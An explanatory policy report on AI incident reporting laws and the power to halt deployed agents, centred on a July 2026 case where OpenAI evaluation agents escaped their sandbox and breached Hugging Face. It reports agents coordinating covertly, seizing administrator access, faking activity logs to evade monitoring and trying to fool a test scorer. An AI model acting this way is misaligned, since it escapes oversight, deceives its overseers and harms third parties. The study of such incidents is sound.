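# AI incident reporting and the power to suspend deployed AI agents

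## The steps between an AI incident and a halt

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a designated body when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to file such reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed a scheme for the UK, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has published a common reporting format. Some supporters of these schemes want reports mainly to inform government, while others want them to reach a body that can order the system to be switched off.

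The disagreement matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. An agent may still be acting when someone reports an incident, whereas a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer has finished by then.

For a report to end in a halt, people have to do six things, and often they work for different organisations:

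1. Someone notices the event.
2. Someone classifies it, which means deciding whether it is a software fault, a security breach, an AI incident or nothing worth recording.
3. Someone reports it to the recipient, the body to which such reports must go.
4. An official there reads the report and understands it well enough to judge how urgent it is.
5. Someone with halting authority, the legal power to order an AI system's suspension, restriction, withdrawal or recall, decides whether to use that power.
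6. Whoever controls the software or the computers stops the agent.

A single company can complete the whole sequence in minutes. Under a public regime, several organisations each carry out part of it, and a failure at any point leaves the agent running.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case so far involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no direct internet access, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product, but the agents in this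 test ran inside OpenAI and served no customers.

Warnings appeared well before July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traced the trouble to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. Late that month an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

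People had noticed the event, but the main failure at this stage was misclassification. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp what the message board meant. The company treated the event as a software vulnerability, so on 6 July it reported the bug to the software's maker.

By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems, collected credentials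 and copied private code. OpenAI's first statement had described an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Correcting that point took five weeks and outside investigators, which suggests that an incident report filed quickly is likely to be provisional.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack through its own monitoring. Its staff expelled the agents, rebuilt the compromised machines and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, made the attack public before the company knew whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

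At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. One of the main findings, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was that OpenAI went a week without knowing about the breach.

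It is hard to say who stopped the agents. Hugging Face could stop them only on its own machines, and did so. Many of the runs had ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI shut down the evaluation on 19 and 20 July and reported that the prototype's whole model family had been shut down by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### Who can order a halt, and who can carry it out

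OpenAI's chronology lists no order from any public authority. California's law did not require a report, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, though a spokesperson said that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general later began investigating, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is also investigating, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from management's decisions. The advice of 27 June supports their objection, because a person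 looked at the agents' activity and judged that the run could go on.

Even if a public body had been watching, with full power to intervene, it could not have stopped the agents itself. A developer can shut off a model that it runs itself, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, may be able to cut its agents' access, and the host of the computers may be able to disconnect the machines.

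The July case was about as simple as a halt gets. OpenAI had built the models, was using them itself and ran the research cluster, so it could shut them down without going through anyone else. It still needed days to find everything it had to shut down. Stopping one model also didn't remove what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used keys and code left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software store.

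The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, tries to combine the legal power to halt AI models with the practical ability to do so. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account of the incident, large developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. The bill's reporting duty is much narrower, covering only a short list of grave events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". If the July incident happened again, the Secretary could have the legal power and technical means to halt the models but receive no report of the incident.

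OpenAI has changed its internal rules. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and it plans to specify who may decide on a pause. The 30-minute rule looks like the most important change because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas on 27 June uncertainty had favored continuing. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned fixes, so this estimate has not been checked by them.

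### What the OECD counts as an incident

Reporting duties depend on defined terms, and the OECD's definitions are the most widely shared. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) starts from the difference between actual and potential harm.

An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be of one of these kinds:

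- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious AI incident* involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the term includes near misses.

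In these terms, what OpenAI's responders saw on 27 June was at least a hazard. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, and the OECD's public monitor, which collects cases from the news, treated it as one. Its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classes the breach as direct harm to property. It is less clear whether the breach was a *serious* incident, because Perset and Aranda set no threshold for serious harm to property and expect each jurisdiction to set its own.

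The OECD's definitions cover harm that arises while a system is still in development, as well as interactions between several agentic systems. OpenAI had not released these agents to anyone. That therefore does not affect the OECD's classification, but it can matter a great deal under a law written for products on the market.

### The common reporting framework

The OECD followed the definitions with a template for reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from two incident databases, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept 29, of which ten appear in at least three of the four sources and 19 fill gaps.

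Nine of the 29 are basic facts about the incident and the person reporting it. Four describe the harm, three describe the people and rights affected, and four describe the economic setting. One covers training data, three cover the model, and two cover the system's task and degree of autonomy. The last three cover the actions taken, the steps to reproduce the event and anything else. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The table applies those seven, and some of the optional ones, to the July incident as OpenAI might have reported it at the end of that month.

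| Criterion | Mandatory | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | AI agents in an internal test break into another company's systems |
| Description | Yes | Agents in a hacking evaluation reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, 11 to 13 July 2026 |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause; also human error (inadequate monitoring) |
| Submitter | Yes | Works for the organisation that developed the system |
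| Supporting material | Yes | Public statements of 16 and 21 July |
| Severity | Yes | Incident, or serious incident |
| Harm type | Yes | Economic/property |
| Name and version of the system | No | GPT-5.6 Sol; an internal research prototype |
| Breadth of deployment | No | Other: internal evaluation |
| Interaction of multiple AI systems | No | Yes, through a shared message board |
| Maximum autonomy level | No | High (human out of the loop) |
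| Actions taken | No | Ceasing: evaluation stopped 19 to 20 July |

A submitter can complete every mandatory field without naming the system, its developer or the date. This is reasonable because the framework is open to anyone, including victims, and on 16 July Hugging Face could not have said whose agents had attacked it. Countries that adopt the template may make more fields mandatory.

None of the 29 criteria covers whether the system is still running or who can switch it off, which is the larger gap for someone deciding whether to order a halt. The closest is "ceasing", an option under actions taken, which records a stop that has already happened.

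Perset and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guidance on corrective action after an incident and leave each country to respond under its own laws. Their framework standardises what goes into a report but gives no one the authority to halt anything, and the only destination it proposes for reports is the OECD's own monitor. A companion OECD article, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, lists "preemptive interventions" as an expected benefit of identifying risky systems early, but these would fall to national authorities, where they have the power to intervene.

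After the July incident, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, called for American protocols that specify what reports on models used inside AI companies must contain, who receives them and when they are due. It also called for agencies able to receive, verify and assess the reports. The OECD's template could supply most of the content, but national or state governments have to set the recipients and deadlines and provide capable agencies.

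## The case for reporting as a source of information: the UK proposals and California's law

On one view, the main job of whoever receives incident reports is to learn from them. Governments know much less than AI companies about how AI systems fail, and companies may be reluctant to volunteer bad news. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that a duty to report narrows this gap. They add that real incidents can settle political and factual disagreements in a field that has no agreed best practice yet.

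A government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease it. Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

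Companies may also report more to a body with modest powers. A company that expects its report to end in a shutdown order has a reason to define incidents narrowly or look less hard for them. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and pool some reports so that a firm does not suffer for finding its own problems. They also think a legislature can require reports on a wide range of events, including some that harmed nobody, because a short report takes little work. Few of those events would justify switching a system off.

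Finally, reports let someone connect events that seem unrelated to any one company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The agent was linked to OpenAI four days later. An office with early reports from both companies might have made the link sooner, although OpenAI would first have had to recognise that it had something to report.

### The British proposals

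*AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), made this case to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving deployed AI systems since 2014, but DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of the incidents that worried Shaffer Shane most. These included failures of highly capable general models, among them "misaligned agents", and failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. They also included misuse, for example in disinformation or weapons development, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. Some regulators would collect some reports, but Shaffer Shane concluded that they would probably miss the new kinds of harm that the most advanced systems cause.

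The paper describes three uses for incident reports. Regulators would learn how AI is causing harm in practice and could change the rules in response. Reports would also help government coordinate its response to a major incident "where speed is critical" and then investigate the causes. Finally, the AI Safety Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI, and a central team that assesses AI risk would get early warning of larger harms.

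Shaffer Shane recommended that the government take three steps:

1. Create a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.
2. Ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are.
3. Build capacity inside DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

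None of these steps would give DSIT or anyone else a legal power to stop an AI system. The word "respond" comes closest, but the recommendation attaches no power to it. The first step is a partial exception, because a government department that deploys a system can usually stop using it without an order. If a private company runs the agent, DSIT would have to persuade the company to stop it or find a regulator that already had the power to do so.

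The paper takes aviation and medicine as its models because authorities in those industries collect and investigate incident reports. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, can ground aircraft. For medicines, one regulator collects reports of side effects and can also suspend a drug's licence. The comparison therefore supports collecting reports, but it doesn't show that the body that receives them should lack the power to act. Somebody has that power in both industries, and the CLTR recommendations don't specify who would have it for AI.

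Since 2024 the British government has renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Arnold and Llerena describe it as a research body and a source of expertise on what models can do. That description fits the role Shaffer Shane gave it, using incident reports to assess risk.

### What SB 53 requires

California has gone further by making reporting a legal duty. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters.

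The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The bill as it stood in July 2025 defined them more broadly, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft | Any case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
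| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Any case outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | The same, but only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

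The change to the third row probably mattered most in 2026. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines after agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which looks a lot like loss of control causing damage to property. Under the July 2025 wording, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the event was not reportable.

The law's reporting section, as published on the legal database CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. It can use its existing powers to protect people, but the section gives it no new power over the AI system.

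Cal OES's form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item shows that the legislature did expect incidents inside companies. Like the OECD's template, the form has no required field for whether the system is still running. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to, which is a weakness if early reports are as unreliable as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives.

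Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Either Cal OES or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated incidents for the legislature and governor.

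Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that hosts the reporting portal. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The provision on forwarding reports covers incident reports and reports from employees, but it doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits in state laws puzzling, because assessments of unreleased models may be what federal security officials most need to see.

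California may not receive every report, because Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule then complies with SB 53, even if the rule doesn't require it to send reports to California.

### Penalties, and the shutdown rule that California dropped

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Cal OES may receive, review, forward and summarise reports, but the law does not let the agency, the attorney general or anyone else order a developer to suspend a model.

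In the July 2025 version of the bill, reports went to the attorney general, who would also have enforced the law. The final law sends them to Cal OES, which must review each report but cannot bring a case. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can still see the reports.

California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers to build in the ability to shut their models down. According to the committee's analysis, it would also have required safety protocols before training and third-party audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about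 where the technology was heading. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

While SB 53 was in committee, members proposed that developers at least disclose whether they *could* shut down a model under their control. According to the analysis, this was a duty to disclose, and the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require anyone to keep that ability. The enacted law does not require a kill switch, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

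Wiener told Pho that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's shutdown rule may not have made much difference, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not recognize in June that it had an emergency. SB 1047's audits might have helped more with that, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI emphasized mandatory audits when he spoke to Pho. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

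### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

On 10 August 2026, a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told members that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. So the law, which California wrote to learn about such incidents, did not cover the first widely known case of AI agents escaping a developer's control and attacking another company.

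Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative version of this conclusion in July. Nobody had died or suffered injury, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. They then took the definition of the fourth, deception of the developer, element by element:

- **Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arguably met, since the agents had got around restrictions that OpenAI placed on them. But the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
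- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arguably met. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was no part of it.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The hardest to meet. The incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is a long way from the mass casualties that the law has in mind.

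Later evidence strengthens the first element. Pho notes that Wijk and colleagues found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception aimed at monitoring. The third element remains doubtful, because Snow's statement reflects how the agency that receives the reports reads the definition, and a court might read it differently.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the definition is circular. To know whether it must report an event, a developer has to determine whether the event involved deception or showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Often that takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capability, and security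 failures. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so all three have the same problem.

Even under a broader definition, California would not have received a report in time to stop the attack. If OpenAI had recognised a reportable incident in the security alert of 27 June, its 15 days to report would have ended on 12 July, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face. In fact responders misread the alert, so the 15-day period would not have begun. Supporters of reporting as a source of information can accept this. Arnold and Llerena think that events like the Hugging Face breach may even allow "more relaxed reporting timelines", so that a company can deal with the problem first and explain it properly afterwards. They want reports to answer at least two questions that would also matter to someone deciding whether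 to halt an agent: whether any of the harm is continuing, and how hard it was to regain control.

In defense of the law, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that it does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The governor's office replied that Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill, and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The spokesperson's point is fair for ordinary data breaches, which have little to do with AI safety, but in this case a developer's own agents escaped its control. If the law is meant to gather evidence, it should have led to a report of this incident.

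Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, raised the more basic problem that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A low number of reports could mean few incidents, a high threshold or companies failing to report, and the annual summary will not help the legislature tell these apart. The Hugging Face incident, which Cal OES says was not reportable, may not appear in the first summary.

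Most of what the public knows about the attack came from voluntary disclosure, with limits that OpenAI set. It confined the outside investigators to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July, Pho reported, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November, concluded that California still had to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They also list the sorting of incident information among the choices that the state has yet to make. (One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.)

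### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would easily fit this definition. The agents' seizure of OpenAI's own computing cluster on 19 July probably would not, because no other organisation was involved. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, but the request, as reported, did not include a power for the state to order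 a halt.

OpenAI's request may have been partly self-interested. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the rules were extended to them, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The law's revenue threshold currently exempts small firms from many of its duties, so the objection applies more to a future expansion of the rules than to the request itself.

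The legislature had little time to respond because its session ended on 31 August. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, highlights two new AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of independent verification. Its main points do not include an amendment to SB 53, so OpenAI's request appears to have failed for 2026. In early September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called on the companies directly to make an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

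### The attorney general's lawsuit

California eventually asked a court to restrain OpenAI under older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models in an environment they could escape from, though it knew the models were dangerous. Both laws allow a court to order conduct to stop, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only fines.

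Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*). If the state wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which Cal OES could not do with an incident report. But the state sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and long after OpenAI had shut down the agents involved. An injunction could govern future tests, but a court might take months or years to grant one.

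The suit also bears on how much the state can learn without a broad duty to report. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reporting law might have produced such a figure routinely, but this one came out of an investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

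Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint also mentions a pause that actually happened. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was suspending the training of its most capable models, and the suspension ended on 1 October, more than six weeks before the state went to court.

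## The case for reporting to a body that can order a withdrawal: the EU AI Act

California had to go to court for an order against OpenAI because the agency that receives incident reports cannot issue one. Under the EU AI Act, reports go to authorities that can also order a company to change, withdraw or recall a product.

The EU AI Act follows the model of product safety law. A manufacturer that learns its heater has caused a fire must tell the national regulator, which can take the heater off the market without persuading another agency to act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's commentary, lists early warning and timely corrective measures among the purposes of the Act's reporting duty.

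The case for this arrangement is arguably stronger for AI agents than for heaters. A company has commercial reasons to keep an agent running, while much of the harm may fall on others. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert. An outside authority has no research schedule to protect. It also has a reason to ask whether the agent is still running, which neither the OECD's template nor California's form requires a company to state. Even if the authority never orders a recall, the possibility may give companies a reason to fix problems first.

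As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Reports about high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety equipment. The provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

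- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a much lower bar than California's, where property damage counts only above $1 billion. But the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

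The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices and some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

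A provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. That rule concerns investigations and requires only notice, so it shouldn't prevent a provider from switching off a dangerous agent at once.

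### What the authority has to do

The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. These measures are set out in Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, to which Article 73 refers. Under Article 19, officials assess how severe the hazard is and how likely it is to occur. If they find a serious risk, they must keep the product off the market, and they must have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk. They therefore have discretion in judging whether the risk is serious and whether a lesser remedy would work, but they must act on those judgments.

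A report never triggers a halt automatically. Article 73 allows for national authorities taking no action, since it requires them to notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it".

Withdrawing an AI system only prevents further supply, so an agent already deployed in a customer's business would keep running. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already use.

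These time limits are also too long for an agent that can do harm within days. If the provider uses its full 15 days and the authority its full seven, the authority acts on day 22, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days. Regulation 2019/1020 also normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, which is longer than the seven days in Article 73. In urgent cases, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards, and a quick halt would probably depend on this exception.

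Companies themselves must act faster. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

Both duties apply without an official's decision. Article 26 is the closest thing in the Act to an automatic halt, and it falls on a company that can often cut off the agent's access itself. But someone at that company still has to recognise the danger, and OpenAI's response failed at that step in June.

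### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Most of this system does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

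The delay covers the test for what counts as high-risk, along with Articles 20 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it took effect in August 2026 as planned. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and because the rules that define those systems do not apply yet, it seems to bind almost no one for now.

A transitional rule in the Omnibus supports this reading. A high-risk system put on the market before the new dates will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some agents launched before December 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years.

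The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments until 7 November 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Providers need final guidance mainly to decide which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raised the difficulty of applying the seriousness threshold uniformly, since the rest of the procedure depends on it.

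### Reports about general-purpose models

A separate reporting duty already applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 55 of the Act, they must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. The Code allows two days for critical infrastructure incidents, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm, the same limits as in Article 73. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, the category that best fits the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed the full Code.

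The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly answers the worry that companies will hide incidents from a regulator that can punish them, but a company that files a report could still face a recall.

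The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word "request" is milder than the power behind it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply with the Act, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.)

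Article 93 has no equivalent of the seven-day rule. The Commission may receive a report and do nothing, or it may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments. Its capacity is also limited. Shortly before the powers took effect, the unit that would use them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

### Which agents fall under which authority

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose and only loosely on its capabilities. Annex III lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and justice. The list does not include general agents that write code or book travel, and it did not include OpenAI's hacking evaluation.

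An agent can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus narrowed this category by excluding systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A firm that sets a general agent to rank job applicants may become the provider of a new high-risk system and take on the duty to report. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must then give the firm documentation, technical access and information about the known ways the system fails, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. This exception could leave a customer responsible for investigating an agent that it cannot properly inspect.

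The Omnibus also moved supervision of many agents from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same developer or another company in its group. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the justice system, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The table applies these rules to four imaginary agents, assuming that the general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

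| Agent | Who receives the provider's report | Reporting duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
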